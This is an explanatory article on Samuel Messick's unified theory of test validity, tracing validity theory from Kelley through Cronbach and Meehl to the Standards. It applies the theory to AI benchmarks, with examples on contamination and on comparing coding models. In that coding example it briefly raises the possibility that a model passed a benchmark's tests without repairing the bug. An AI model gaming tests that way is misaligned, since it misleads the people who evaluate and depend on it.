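# Messick's unified theory of validity: judging what a test score supports

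## Tests, scores and the older view that a test is valid or not

Validity, a central concept in educational and psychological testing, concerns what people can justifiably conclude from a test score about the person who earned it, and what they may reasonably do with that score. Samuel Messick (1931–1998), an American psychologist at the test developer Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave the concept a very influential modern form. He applied validity to the interpretations and uses of scores, and defined it as one overall judgement of how well they are supported. Earlier writers had mostly called tests themselves valid or invalid, and some theorists still do. Validity now also matters to people who evaluate AI models, since they too draw large conclusions from scores on fixed sets of questions.

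A mathematics test for twelve-year-olds might consist mostly of word problems, some a paragraph long. A pupil who reads slowly, or who is still learning the language of the test, may score badly without being bad at mathematics. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) mention a similar case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. If students often go wrong because they misread the question, a low score no longer implies what it seemed to imply. Other conclusions from the scores would still be sound, so it would be misleading to call the whole test invalid. A high score is good evidence that a pupil knows the mathematics, because the problems can hardly be solved without it, and a low score from a fluent reader is informative too. If the school wants to predict who will struggle in a science course with a wordy textbook, the reading load may even improve the prediction. But a poor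 reader's low score doesn't justify concluding that the pupil is weak in mathematics, or making a decision on that basis, such as assigning the pupil to a remedial arithmetic class.

A score here is any summary of performance, such as a count of right answers, a grade or an examiner's "pass". A construct is an attribute that people take a score to reflect but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical competence, reading ability or anxiety. A criterion is an outcome or another measure, outside the test, that the score should predict or match. For example, an employer hopes that scores on a block-moving test will predict output on an assembly line. Reliability is the consistency of scores over repeated measurement. If the same pupils sit two versions of the mathematics test a week apart and finish in nearly the same order, the scores are reliable, even if the slow readers lose marks both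 times.

AI researchers mostly work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, a benchmark might have five hundred school mathematics problems and give one point for each correct final answer. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, and the construct might be mathematical reasoning. A criterion might be how often engineers find mistakes in the calculations the model does for them at work.

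### Measuring what the test purports to measure

According to the history chapter in the fifth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026), the study of validity has several separate but related histories, including one of test theory and another of the people who shaped practice, and no single line of theory leads to the present. The views of validity that dominated between 1920 and 1980 overlapped for decades, and none disappeared when a new one emerged.

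The oldest definition of validity is the one most people would still give. *Clarifying the concept of validity* cites two writers of 1921, Buckingham and Courtis, for the idea that a valid test measures what it should measure. Later authors quote Truman Kelley, a Stanford professor of education and psychology, who wrote in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927) that the problem of validity is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". The psychologist Henry Garrett used nearly the same words in the 1930s. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (Shaw and Crisp, 2011) reports that this view prevailed throughout the first half of the twentieth century.

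This definition makes validity a property of the test itself. A test either measures what it claims to measure or it does not, whoever takes it and however the results are used. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, gives two reasons why this proved inadequate. First, a test can satisfy the definition and still be useless. Suppose a developer defines extroversion as speaking in a loud voice and writes questions such as whether other people complain of the noise. The test measures exactly what it purports to measure, but it probably wouldn't help a company choose good telemarketers. Second, most constructs in social science are too hard to pin down for anyone to check whether a test measures them. People then tend to define the construct as whatever the test named after it measures, as Edwin Boring did with intelligence in 1923. The definition also doesn't allow for a test that works for only some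 of the people who take it. A careful teacher asked whether the wordy test measures mathematics could only answer "for some pupils", which Kelley's definition does not permit.

### Validity as a correlation

Testers needed a procedure as well as a definition, and they found one in the correlation coefficient, then a fairly new tool. The coefficient, r, describes how closely two sets of scores move together. To calculate it, a researcher first restates each person's two scores as distances from the group average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread). The researcher then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products:

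r = (1/n) Σ zₓz_y

Here n is the number of people, and zₓ and z_y are the two distances for one person. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two sets of scores fall on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Suppose scores on a selection test correlate 0.3 with supervisors' ratings a year later. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which here is 9 per cent. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, receive a rating 0.3 standard deviations above average. If both measures follow the bell curve, about 60 per cent of the people in the top half on the test end up in the top half on the ratings, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That edge may well be worth having for an employer who hires hundreds of people a year, but the score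 is a weak guide to how any one applicant will be rated.

Before the First World War, psychologists mostly correlated their measures with one another, and many thought it unscientific to check a test against practical success. In *Evaluating Test Validity*, Shepard (1993) says this changed with the success of the Army Alpha, a group test given to US Army recruits. From 1920 to 1950, specialists judged a test by its correlation with a criterion, and by the 1940s many of them used "validity" to mean the correlation coefficient itself. J. P. Guilford stated this view bluntly in 1946: "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Anne Anastasi, another psychologist, later called this "blind empiricism".

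The word "for" in Guilford's sentence already makes validity relative, so the wordy mathematics test could be valid for predicting science grades but poor for predicting something else. But each validity was still a fixed number that belonged to the test, and nobody had to say what the scores meant.

A correlation can mislead if nobody has explained it. Shepard retells an example from the industrial psychologist Robert Guion, in which arm length correlated with packing speed on an assembly line. The correlation arose from the arbitrary distance at which the examinees sat from their materials, so moving the chairs would remove the apparent validity of arm length. A missing correlation can also mislead. Strength matters in firefighting, but among recruits who have all passed a minimum standard of strength, the stronger ones may not do the job better, so a sensible strength test may not correlate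 with performance.

The more damaging objection is that the criterion itself may leave out important parts of the job. John Jenkins, who had helped the US Navy develop tests for choosing combat pilots, warned in 1946 that investigators tend to choose whatever outcome is convenient to measure, and may find later that it was a small and unimportant part of the job. In an example Bandalos takes from Jenkins, examiners can score piloting skill objectively. Judgement and emotional adjustment are arguably just as important, but they are harder to measure and so may be left out of the criterion. A test could then correlate strongly with the criterion while the Navy still selected pilots who lacked judgement.

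If the criterion needs validating, one must find a further criterion to validate it against, and so on without end. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain drawing test are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one patient as rigid even though the patient does not count the dots. Asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the patient, otherwise easy-going, leaned over to straighten a skewed desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and that it is arbitrary to call one the test and the other the standard.

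Sometimes a test comes to be trusted over the criterion first used to check it. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their schoolteachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained of the stupidity of a child with an IQ of 135, psychologists asked what had held back the child's work or distorted the teachers' judgement, rather than concluding that the test had failed. Cronbach and Meehl compare this with the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later accepted as a better measure of heat than touch. If a test can become a better measure than its criterion, validity cannot consist in agreement with that criterion.

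### Content, criterion and construct

In 1954 the American Psychological Association (APA) published its *Technical Recommendations*, the first professional standards for tests. They named four types of validity, each suited to a different aim. Predictive validity was the correlation between a test and a later criterion, such as college grades. Concurrent validity was the correlation with a criterion measured at about the same time, which mattered when a cheap test was meant to replace an expensive one. The 1966 revision merged these two into criterion-related validity, which left three types.

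To show content validity, a tester defined a universe of tasks, such as everything in a year's mathematics syllabus, and argued that the questions sampled it fairly. Construct validity applied to tests of qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, which no criterion or list of tasks could fully define. Under all three types, testers attributed validity to the test itself, based on its representative questions, its correlation with a criterion, or its connection to an attribute that nobody could see.

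Content validity had a sound motive. A history teacher wants to know whether an examination covers what the class has studied, and a correlation with some other examination is a poor substitute. The weakness is that people often answer questions in ways the experts who approved them did not foresee. Cronbach and Meehl cite a test called Interpretation of Data, meant to measure reasoning, on which scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question said. Shepard's example is the Advanced Placement examinations, which American pupils take for college credit and whose developers work from careful curriculum specifications. In several subjects, men found the multiple-choice parts relatively easier and women found the essays relatively easier, which suggests that something besides knowledge of the subject, perhaps writing ability,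 may affect the scores. Reading the syllabus would not have revealed this difference. Shaw and Crisp add that the experts sometimes had a stake in the test, and that their review did not involve any scores.

In 1975 Messick proposed dropping the term "content validity" because a review of content supports a conclusion about the test, whereas validity concerns the meaning of scores and responses. Yalow and Popham objected in 1983 that testers would then neglect coverage. That worry was reasonable, and it is a reason to inspect a test's content, but not to rely on that inspection alone. Some specialists in the 1970s did rely on it alone, holding that criterion-referenced tests, which compare a pupil with a set standard rather than with other pupils, were automatically valid because of how developers had constructed them.

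Another defect of the three types was that testers could choose which one to claim. A publisher with a syllabus and a panel of teachers could claim content validity for the wordy mathematics test, and one who had found a correlation with science grades could claim criterion-related validity. Neither would have had to ask what the score meant for a pupil who read badly. The 1974 edition of the standards stated that the aspects of validity were interrelated and that only rarely did one alone matter. In practice, testers continued to treat them as separate, partly because in 1978 four US federal agencies gave the distinctions legal force in their guidelines on employee selection.

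Guion complained in 1980 that the profession had turned the three types of validity into "something of a holy trinity representing three different roads to psychometric salvation". Frank Landy, another personnel psychologist, compared the lawsuits over employment tests to primitive stamp collecting, in which each test had to fit wholly into one of three spaces in the album. Checking for all three types was hardly better. Anastasi described researchers who ticked off content, criterion and construct in turn, whatever the test was for, and then relaxed.

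### Cronbach and Meehl's network

The ideas for a different approach had been in print since 1955. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had both served on the APA committee, and they wrote their paper to explain the committee's main new idea, construct validity. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Claims about a postulated attribute are difficult to test. To address this, they drew on the philosophy of science of the time, which held that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking system of these laws a nomological network, "nomological" meaning law-like.

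The laws in the network connect observable things with one another, constructs with observable things, or constructs with one another. In psychology, these laws are nearly always statistical. At least some must involve something observable, since otherwise the theory predicts nothing. To validate an interpretation, a researcher adds to the network the claim that the test measures the construct, works out what should then happen, and gathers data to check.

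Cronbach and Meehl's illustration uses invented figures. Scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology examination. Using X only to predict sweating needs no defence, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states score highest among four diagnosed groups. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, although a measure of ambition should correlate with them. The ambition explanation therefore looks weak, and the researcher can hold the anxiety interpretation with some confidence.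 No single figure could have settled the matter, and the near-zero correlations are as important to the conclusion as the large ones.

The same reasoning applies to the wordy mathematics test. If its scores reflect mathematical competence alone, rewriting the problems in short, plain sentences should barely change the pupils' ranking. If weak readers rise sharply, their original scores did not reflect mathematical competence alone, which neither a panel of experts nor a correlation with school grades would have shown the teacher.

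A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one because the test may not measure the construct, the theory around the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl treat the choice among these explanations as a gamble about where further research will be productive, but they insist that anyone who changes the theory to save the test must collect new data for the changed version. They are stricter with test users, who in their view have no justification for basing final decisions on the score until the evidence is in.

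Validity on this account comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, a tentative estimate is that at least 36 per cent is relevant. The share that reflects creativity then lies between 36 and 84 per cent.

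It also follows that "Is this test valid?" is in one sense a naive question. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Their example was the Rorschach inkblot test, from which clinicians drew dozens of separate conclusions about personality. Some might be sound and others worthless, so each needed its own evidence. Later writers have emphasized the point about inferences, but Cronbach and Meehl also thought it defensible to speak, cautiously, of confidence in a test as a whole. If one theory underlies all of a test's scales, success with many of them gives some reason to trust the rest.

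The plan was hard to carry out in psychology, which had few laws to put in a network. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that the field worked with "crude, half-explicit formulations", and in 1989 Cronbach called it pretentious to have dressed up an immature science in positivist language. Shepard argues that one can drop the philosophy and keep the core of the plan, which is to state what the score is supposed to mean and then look for evidence against it.

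Cronbach and Meehl disclaimed any preference for construct validity over the other types, and the 1954 recommendations advised studying it when no good criterion existed. But Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that finding out which constructs account for performance is desirable for almost any test. The psychologist Jane Loevinger went further in 1957, arguing that since the other types were all ad hoc, "construct validity is the whole of validity from a scientific point of view". Bandalos quotes her comparison with boiling an egg, which one can learn to do by trial and error or by understanding the chemistry of proteins. In Loevinger's view, a correlation with a criterion is trial-and-error knowledge and adds no more to psychology than a recipe adds to chemistry.

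A recipe may be enough for an employer with one job to fill and good records. Loevinger argued that clinicians and testers face few such decisions, compared with the many in which a deeper knowledge of theory would help. Her point is strongest where circumstances change, because someone who knows only that a test has predicted success in the past cannot tell whether it will do so for new applicants or a redesigned job.

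Loevinger's view that there is only one type of validity took about thirty years to prevail. Cronbach came closer to it in 1971, when he wrote that one validates an interpretation of data from a specified procedure, and by 1980 Guion and others in personnel psychology wanted to bring all the evidence under construct validity. Messick had been writing papers on the same problem, and he gathered the results in a 214-page report for ETS, *Validity* (1987). The report starts from Loevinger's view and extends it from the meaning of scores to the consequences of using them.

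## What Messick proposed

Messick earned a doctorate at Princeton in 1954, with a thesis on social attitudes, and worked at ETS from 1956 until retirement. Some of the earliest steps towards the theory came from personality testing, where there is no syllabus to determine what a test should contain and no single outcome that shows whether the scores are right. Messick later traced the idea that validity includes the consequences of testing to a 1964 conference paper on personality measures and college performance. Two articles in *American Psychologist* developed this idea: "The Standard Problem" (1975), on meaning and values in measurement, and "Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment" (1980).

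*The Once and Future Issues of Validity* (1986) already contained Messick's central claim, that every conclusion people draw from a score depends on some account of the construct. This includes conclusions about how much of a syllabus a pupil knows or how well an applicant will do the job. The 1987 report set out the full framework, and a 91-page chapter, also called "Validity", presented it in the third edition of *Educational Measurement* in 1989. Shepard called that chapter a landmark and the culmination of a decade in which validity theory had changed unusually fast. Messick published a much shorter statement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, in 1995, based on a keynote address in Stockholm.

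### The definition

In the 1995 article, Messick defines validity as an overall judgment of how well empirical evidence and theoretical rationales support "the adequacy and appropriateness of interpretations and actions" based on test scores or other kinds of assessment.

Validity is an overall judgement, so no single number can represent it. Someone has to weigh a correlation, a review of the questions and a report on what happened to the pupils, which have no common unit. According to a slide by NAGB, the board that oversees the US national school assessments, the 1989 chapter used "integrated" and "inferences" where the later article uses "overall" and "interpretations". The changes seem minor, since interpreting a score means drawing inferences from it.

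In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), Messick wrote that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none", and that new findings can strengthen or undermine it over time. A school might have enough evidence to offer a low-scoring child extra help, which does little harm if the score is wrong, but not nearly enough to make the child repeat a year.

Judging validity requires both evidence and a rationale. Guion's arm-length measure was supported by a correlation, but there was no good reason why long arms should matter. Experts who approve a test by reading it have reasons but no data. Messick thought that almost any information about a test could help show what its scores mean, and that it helps more when someone explicitly checks how well it fits the theory. If a questionnaire measures impulse control, scores should rise between childhood and young adulthood. Scores on a knowledge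 test should rise after teaching. Experts and novices should approach a problem-solving test differently, which a researcher can check by having them think aloud.

The article does not define "adequacy" and "appropriateness" separately. A natural reading is that a conclusion is adequate if the evidence is strong enough to support it, and appropriate if it suits the person, the purpose and the values at stake. Messick treated such qualities as inseparable in practice, so the exact boundary seems to matter little.

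The phrase "interpretations and actions" matters more, because it means the judgement covers both what a score is taken to mean and what is done with it. "This child reads less well than most eight-year-olds" is an interpretation, and moving the child to a remedial class is an action. Evidence can support the interpretation without justifying the action, for example if the class does not help.

Messick also used "score" broadly enough to include a clinician's written appraisal or a judgement on a portfolio of work. A score could describe something other than a person, such as the solidarity of a group, the quality of an artistic product or the dropout rate of a school. He did not discuss AI models, but a benchmark score fits his use of the term.

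### Why validity cannot belong to the test

Messick refused to call a test valid because its scores depend on the people who take it and the setting in which they take it, as well as on its questions. When the people or the setting change, the same score may mean something different.

The Health Literacy Questionnaire is a good example. It has 44 questions about how people find, understand and use health information, researchers have used it in over 80 countries, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Gill, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a validity testing plan for a patient-reported outcome measure*, considered using it in the prisons of New South Wales, where no such evidence existed. Prisoners have little control over their daily routine, and they may give the answers they think the authorities want. Some questions ask how easily people find their way through the healthcare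 system. A low score on these might point to a lack of knowledge or confidence in a suburb, but in a prison it might largely reflect the prison's rules. Although the wording was the same, evidence from other settings could not establish what the scores would mean in prison, so Gill and colleagues proposed interviews in which prisoners explain how they understood each question and why they answered as they did.

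Messick held that researchers have to keep checking whether a score means the same thing across people and settings, so validation is never quite finished. His argument shows only that the meaning of scores can vary. Some tests may give scores that mean the same thing almost everywhere, and calling such a test valid would do little harm. But nobody could know that a test was like this without first checking the interpretation of its scores in many places.

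### One concept and many kinds of evidence

In Messick's theory, the older types of validity become kinds of evidence. A content review helps establish what a score means, and the limits of that meaning, by showing which parts of a subject the score covers. The review also depends on a view of the construct, because nobody can judge whether a set of questions fairly represents mathematical competence without some idea of what that competence includes.

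Messick treated correlations with a criterion in a similar way. He held that such a correlation should make sense given what the test is supposed to measure and what the criterion is supposed to represent. If it does, it supports the interpretation of both. He took this point from a 1950 paper by Harold Gulliksen, who had supervised his doctorate. This approach also eases the problem of validating each criterion against a further one. When a reasoning test predicts supervisors' ratings, the employer learns something about both, and neither has to serve as the fixed standard for the other.

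In Messick's unified view, a tester must argue convincingly that the available evidence justifies using a score, despite the evidence that is missing. One good study is not enough, but the tester does not have to collect every kind of evidence before using the score. For example, a firm may have too few employees for a useful correlation, ratings too unreliable to trust, or too narrow a range of scores to compare because it hired only high scorers. Messick would then put more weight on evidence that the test measures the construct and that the construct matters for the job.

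Messick required at least defensible convergent and discriminant evidence. Testers who had both could do without any particular form of supplementary evidence. Convergent evidence shows that scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that they agree less with measures of different constructs. In Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example, the correlation with the established scale was convergent evidence, and the near-zero correlations were discriminant evidence. Without both kinds, a tester cannot distinguish the intended interpretation from rival ones.

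### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick named two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when a mathematics test contains no geometry. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when mathematics scores depend partly on reading ability or willingness to guess.

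High reliability is no protection against either. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and if the sources of a score are unrelated to one another, their variances simply add up. With invented figures for the wordy mathematics test:

total variance (100) = mathematics (60) + reading (30) + chance (10)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not due to chance. Pupils' reading is about as stable from week to week as their mathematics, so it counts towards reliability, which is (60 + 30)/100 = 0.90. A publisher could truthfully advertise that figure even though a third of the stable differences between pupils' scores came from reading. The calculation also takes no account of the missing geometry.

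Messick thought that both threats are present in every assessment, and reducing one can make the other worse. If the developer replaces the word problems with bare sums, slow readers no longer lose marks for reading slowly. But the test then no longer measures the skill of turning a described situation into a calculation, which many teachers would count as an important part of mathematics.

Irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes a task harder for some people for reasons outside the construct, which lowers their scores. Messick's main example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, as the wordy mathematics test does. He regarded this kind of difficulty as a major source of bias and unfairness. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores. A badly written question may contain a clue to its answer, some pupils may already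 know a passage in a reading test well, or a musician in a sight-reading examination may be given a piece they have practised for months.

Both have close counterparts in AI evaluation. A scoring program that accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2" creates irrelevant difficulty for a model that tends to write fractions. If a model's training data contained the benchmark's questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, the model has much the same advantage as the musician who has practised the piece.

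What counts as irrelevant depends on the interpretation, a matter Messick called "tricky and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill might well be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics set out in 1989. According to Messick, whether to include the skill depends on how good the evidence and arguments for it are. A publisher could relabel a knowledge test as a test of mathematical power to justify its reading load, but the test would then have to cover the broader construct. If pupils had to read long problems but never explain their reasoning, the test would underrepresent mathematical power.

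People sometimes add irrelevant variance to scores on purpose. For example, employers in the United States had used "within-group norming", which compares applicants only with others of the same racial or ethnic group, to reduce the effect of group differences on hiring. Messick argued that an adjusted score no longer has the meaning of the original one, and that psychologists should keep such adjustments distinct from the measurement of the construct. He did not argue here about whether the social aim of the adjustment was right.

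### Evidence and consequences, interpretation and use

Messick wanted a framework in which testers could not overlook values and consequences. He crossed two distinctions. A tester can justify testing by evidence about what the scores mean or by the consequences of relying on them, and can do this for an interpretation or for a use. The 1995 version has these four cells:

| Basis of justification | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
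|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity + relevance and utility |
| Consequences | Construct validity + value implications | Construct validity + relevance and utility + value implications + social consequences |

Relevance is how much the score bears on the purpose it is used for. Utility is the benefit of testing compared with its cost. Value implications are the ideas of good and bad that come with a construct's name, the theory behind it, or a broader ideology, such as one about what a learner is.

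Suppose a primary school gives its eight-year-olds a test of reading comprehension and moves the lowest scorers to a remedial class. For the top left cell, the school needs evidence that the scores reflect comprehension. Children who score well should also be able to retell a story to a teacher. The scores should agree less closely with arithmetic marks than with performance on the retelling, and children should not be able to guess the answers without reading the passages.

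Using the scores for placement requires more evidence. The remedial class may teach children to sound out words, while many of the low scorers can already do that and have trouble following what they read. In that case the score has little relevance to the placement, even if it measures comprehension well. To judge utility, the school needs to know whether children gain more in the remedial class than similar children do in the ordinary one, and whether the gain is worth the testing time and the extra teacher. A high correlation between the scores and later reading marks would not show that the remedial class helps, since the low scorers might do badly in either class.

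The bottom left cell concerns what the interpretation implies. "Reading ability" suggests something settled in the child, whereas "reading attainment" leaves open the possibility that the school has taught the child badly. In Messick's view, such implications are part of the score's meaning and often lead people to act on it, so a tester should check whether the evidence supports them. If low scorers improve sharply after ten weeks of good teaching, any suggestion of a fixed ability was wrong. Messick advised looking at the score from several value positions and drawing from each a rival explanation that data could test.

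The last cell covers what happens to the children. Some may catch up, while others may miss science lessons, lose confidence or stay in the bottom group for years. Messick wanted testers to consider likely effects beforehand and actual effects afterwards, and to compare the plan with alternatives, such as observation by teachers or extra help for the whole class. Bad effects do not by themselves make a use invalid. They count against validity when a fault in the test causes them, for example if bilingual children fill the remedial class because the passages assume knowledge of local customs. If those children do read less well, their numbers in the class are a matter for social policy. Specialists still dispute whether consequences belong in a theory of validity.

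A software company choosing an AI model for its engineers can go through the same cells. It might compare two models on a public benchmark of bugs from open-source projects. For each bug, a model receives a bug report and the code, and scores a point if the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. Suppose one model repairs 82 per cent of the bugs and the other 77 per cent.

The company might interpret the five-point gap to mean that the first model is better at repairing software. It would need evidence against some obvious alternative explanations. The first model's training data may have included more of the published repairs, or the model may have run in a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and takes it through a task). It may also have passed tests without repairing the bug. Even if the interpretation holds, the benchmark may have little relevance to a company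 whose engineers work on a large private program in an old language. Utility depends on what each model costs to run and how long engineers spend checking its work, and the cheaper model could easily have greater utility. The managers would probably learn more from a trial on fifty of the company's own past bugs than from the five-point gap.

Some of the value implications come from the benchmark's label. Calling it a test of "software engineering" implies that good engineering consists of passing tests, and a manager who accepts this may overlook whether the code is secure or whether anyone else can read it. The consequences may include faster bug fixes, but engineers may also approve changes they do not understand, and trainees may lose the small repairs they used to learn from. Unlike in the school, these consequences fall mainly on people who were not tested, so an evaluator who checked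 only whether the benchmark treated the two models equally would miss most of them.

Messick admitted that the cells overlap. Social consequences are a form of evidence, which has consequences of its own, and utility counts as both evidence and a consequence. Interpreting a score and using it also each involve the other. He attributed this "conceptual messiness" to dividing what is really one concept. In the school example, a finding that children gain nothing from the remedial class bears on utility and social consequences, and it may also cast doubt on what the test measures.

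By 1990 Messick was describing the table as a "progressive matrix", in which every cell contains construct validity and each new concern adds to it. This helps explain why the cells repeat one another. Shepard (2016) called the matrix a mistake because it led to false dichotomies between aspects of validity that belong together. Her objection is strong if people use the matrix to sort evidence into separate categories, or to assign the top row to psychologists and the bottom row to someone else. It is weaker if they use the matrix as a reminder of what else to ask before acting on a score, as in the two examples above.

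### Six aspects of validity

The 1995 article also divides validity into six aspects, which Messick proposed as general criteria for all educational and psychological measurement:

- Content: whether the tasks are relevant, well made and representative of the construct.
- Substantive: whether a theory explains how people do the tasks, and whether they really do them that way.
- Structural: whether the method of scoring fits what is known about the structure of the construct.
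- Generalizability: whether the score keeps its meaning across tasks, groups, settings, occasions and raters.
- External: whether scores relate to other measures and outcomes as the theory predicts.
- Consequential: what values the interpretation carries and what effects the use has, especially through bias or unfairness.

Most interpretations rely on all six aspects, whether or not anyone says so. The aspects are not new types of validity from which a tester may choose, and a tester who leaves one out should be able to defend the omission. Messick applied the list to a plan that the measurement theorist Michael Kane had published in 1992 for validating a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane's plan listed seven assumptions to check, which touched on every aspect except the structural one. None of them addressed whether a single total score was suitable, although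 a total lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Messick suggested that separate minimum scores for each skill the course requires might place students better.

### The *Standards* of 1999 and 2014

Messick's approach reached working testers largely through the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the successor to the APA's recommendations of 1954. The APA, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish it jointly. US courts treat the *Standards* as an authoritative guide to testing practice, although the document is not law.

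The 1999 edition dropped the division into content, criterion-related and construct validity. It defined validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores "entailed by proposed uses of tests", a wording that the California State Personnel Board copied into its manual on selecting staff. The 2014 edition, which Gill and colleagues quote, has "for proposed uses of tests" instead. Both editions group the evidence under five sources:

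- test content
- response processes, meaning how people arrive at their answers
- internal structure, meaning how the parts of the test relate to one another
- relations to other variables
- the consequences of testing

The five sources correspond closely to Messick's six aspects, except that generalizability has no heading of its own. The 2014 edition covers part of it under relations to other variables, where it discusses whether a correlation found in one workplace will hold in another, and much of the rest in its chapter on reliability.

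The 2014 edition keeps much of the theory unchanged. It describes validity as a unitary concept that comes in degrees, keeps both threats under Messick's names, and rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Under it, developers must support the interpretations and uses they intend, and anyone who puts a test to a new use must justify that use. By the same rule, the company with the coding benchmark could not leave all of the validation to the benchmark's makers.

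Other parts became narrower. The *Standards* omit Messick's matrix and his separate heading for value implications. Their definition of validity covers only interpretations for a proposed use, whereas Messick's covers interpretations and actions. Messick included utility in validity, but the 2014 edition treats weighing costs and benefits mainly as a further step in deciding whether to give the test. The 2014 edition also doesn't require convergent and discriminant evidence in every case. Instead, the tester lists the claims on which an interpretation depends and supports each one. Unintended effects count against validity only if they come from a flaw such as irrelevant variance, a rule close to Messick's own. AERA's *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a set of briefing slides on the 2014 edition, lists among the changes a clearer role for consequences in judging the "theory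 of action" behind a use, meaning the reasons for expecting it to do good. For example, a school district that claims its tests will improve teaching has to show that they do.

The 2014 edition is still current. A joint committee has been revising it since 2024, when AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) listed its members. In a survey that Zahner describes, NCME members had asked for the new edition to cover AI and machine learning, among other topics. In June 2026, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn. AERA's November 2026 newsletter does not mention a draft, so it is unclear whether one came out on time.

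## Is it the test or the interpretation that is valid?

The *Standards* reject the phrase "the validity of the test", but many researchers still use it, and some theorists defend it. A validator has to take a side early. If validity belongs to the test, the validator must find out whether the test measures what it should. If it belongs to an interpretation, the validator must first say which interpretation, because the same scores may support one conclusion and not another.

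### One score, several conclusions

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine an AI model that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Someone might conclude that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues find the conclusion about textbook questions reasonable, arguing that Olympiad problems often require undergraduate techniques. That is generous, since the contest keeps to school mathematics, but the inference is small and fifty textbook questions would test it. The conclusion about expert reasoning needs far more evidence, such as signs that the model adapts to unfamiliar problems and notices when its own approach is failing. Other evidence now supports that conclusion for the strongest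 models, but an Olympiad score alone does not. Whether the Olympiad problems are "valid" therefore depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the score.

Support also varies with the population. Suppose a firm tests all its applicants, takes everyone on for a trial year, and finds that scores correlate 0.50 with job performance. It then keeps only the high scorers and repeats the study on them. Let r be the correlation in the full group, and let u be the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by that in the full group. The correlation in the selected group is

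r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

To see why, we can measure test scores and performance in full-group standard deviations. A person one unit higher on the test is, on average, r units higher on performance. Differences in test scores therefore account for a variance of r² in performance, and everything else accounts for the remaining 1 − r². Among the people the firm keeps, test scores have a standard deviation of only u, so the variance they account for shrinks to r²u², while the rest stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is the standard deviation of the part of performance that goes with the test, ru, divided by the standard deviation of all performance in this group. The formula assumes that the firm selected on test scores alone, that the relation is a straight line, and that performance varies equally around the line at every score.

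If the scores of those who stay are half as spread out as before, u is 0.5 and the correlation falls to 0.25/√0.8125, or about 0.28. Although the test and the criterion are the same in both studies, scores account for 25 per cent of the variation in performance among applicants but less than 8 per cent among the staff. The scores are a fair basis for choosing between applicants but a poor one for choosing whom to promote.

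This result refutes the old idea that a test has one validity coefficient. It supports Messick's view less than it may seem to, because a score means the same thing in both groups. In each, a person who scores one unit higher performs half a unit better on average. The Health Literacy Questionnaire supports his view better, because a low score may mean something different in a prison.

### Validity as a fact about cause and effect

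*The concept of validity* (2004), by the Dutch psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, is the best-known defence of the view that validity belongs to the test itself. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. Their definition is close to Kelley's older one, but it also explains what measuring is.

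Borsboom's 2003 doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of the argument. Borsboom argues there that measurement runs in one direction, from the world to the instrument, whereas a correlation has no direction. The loudness of thunder probably correlates almost perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, since both depend on the size of the discharge and its distance, but a sound meter doesn't measure light. Similarly, bathroom scales don't measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80.

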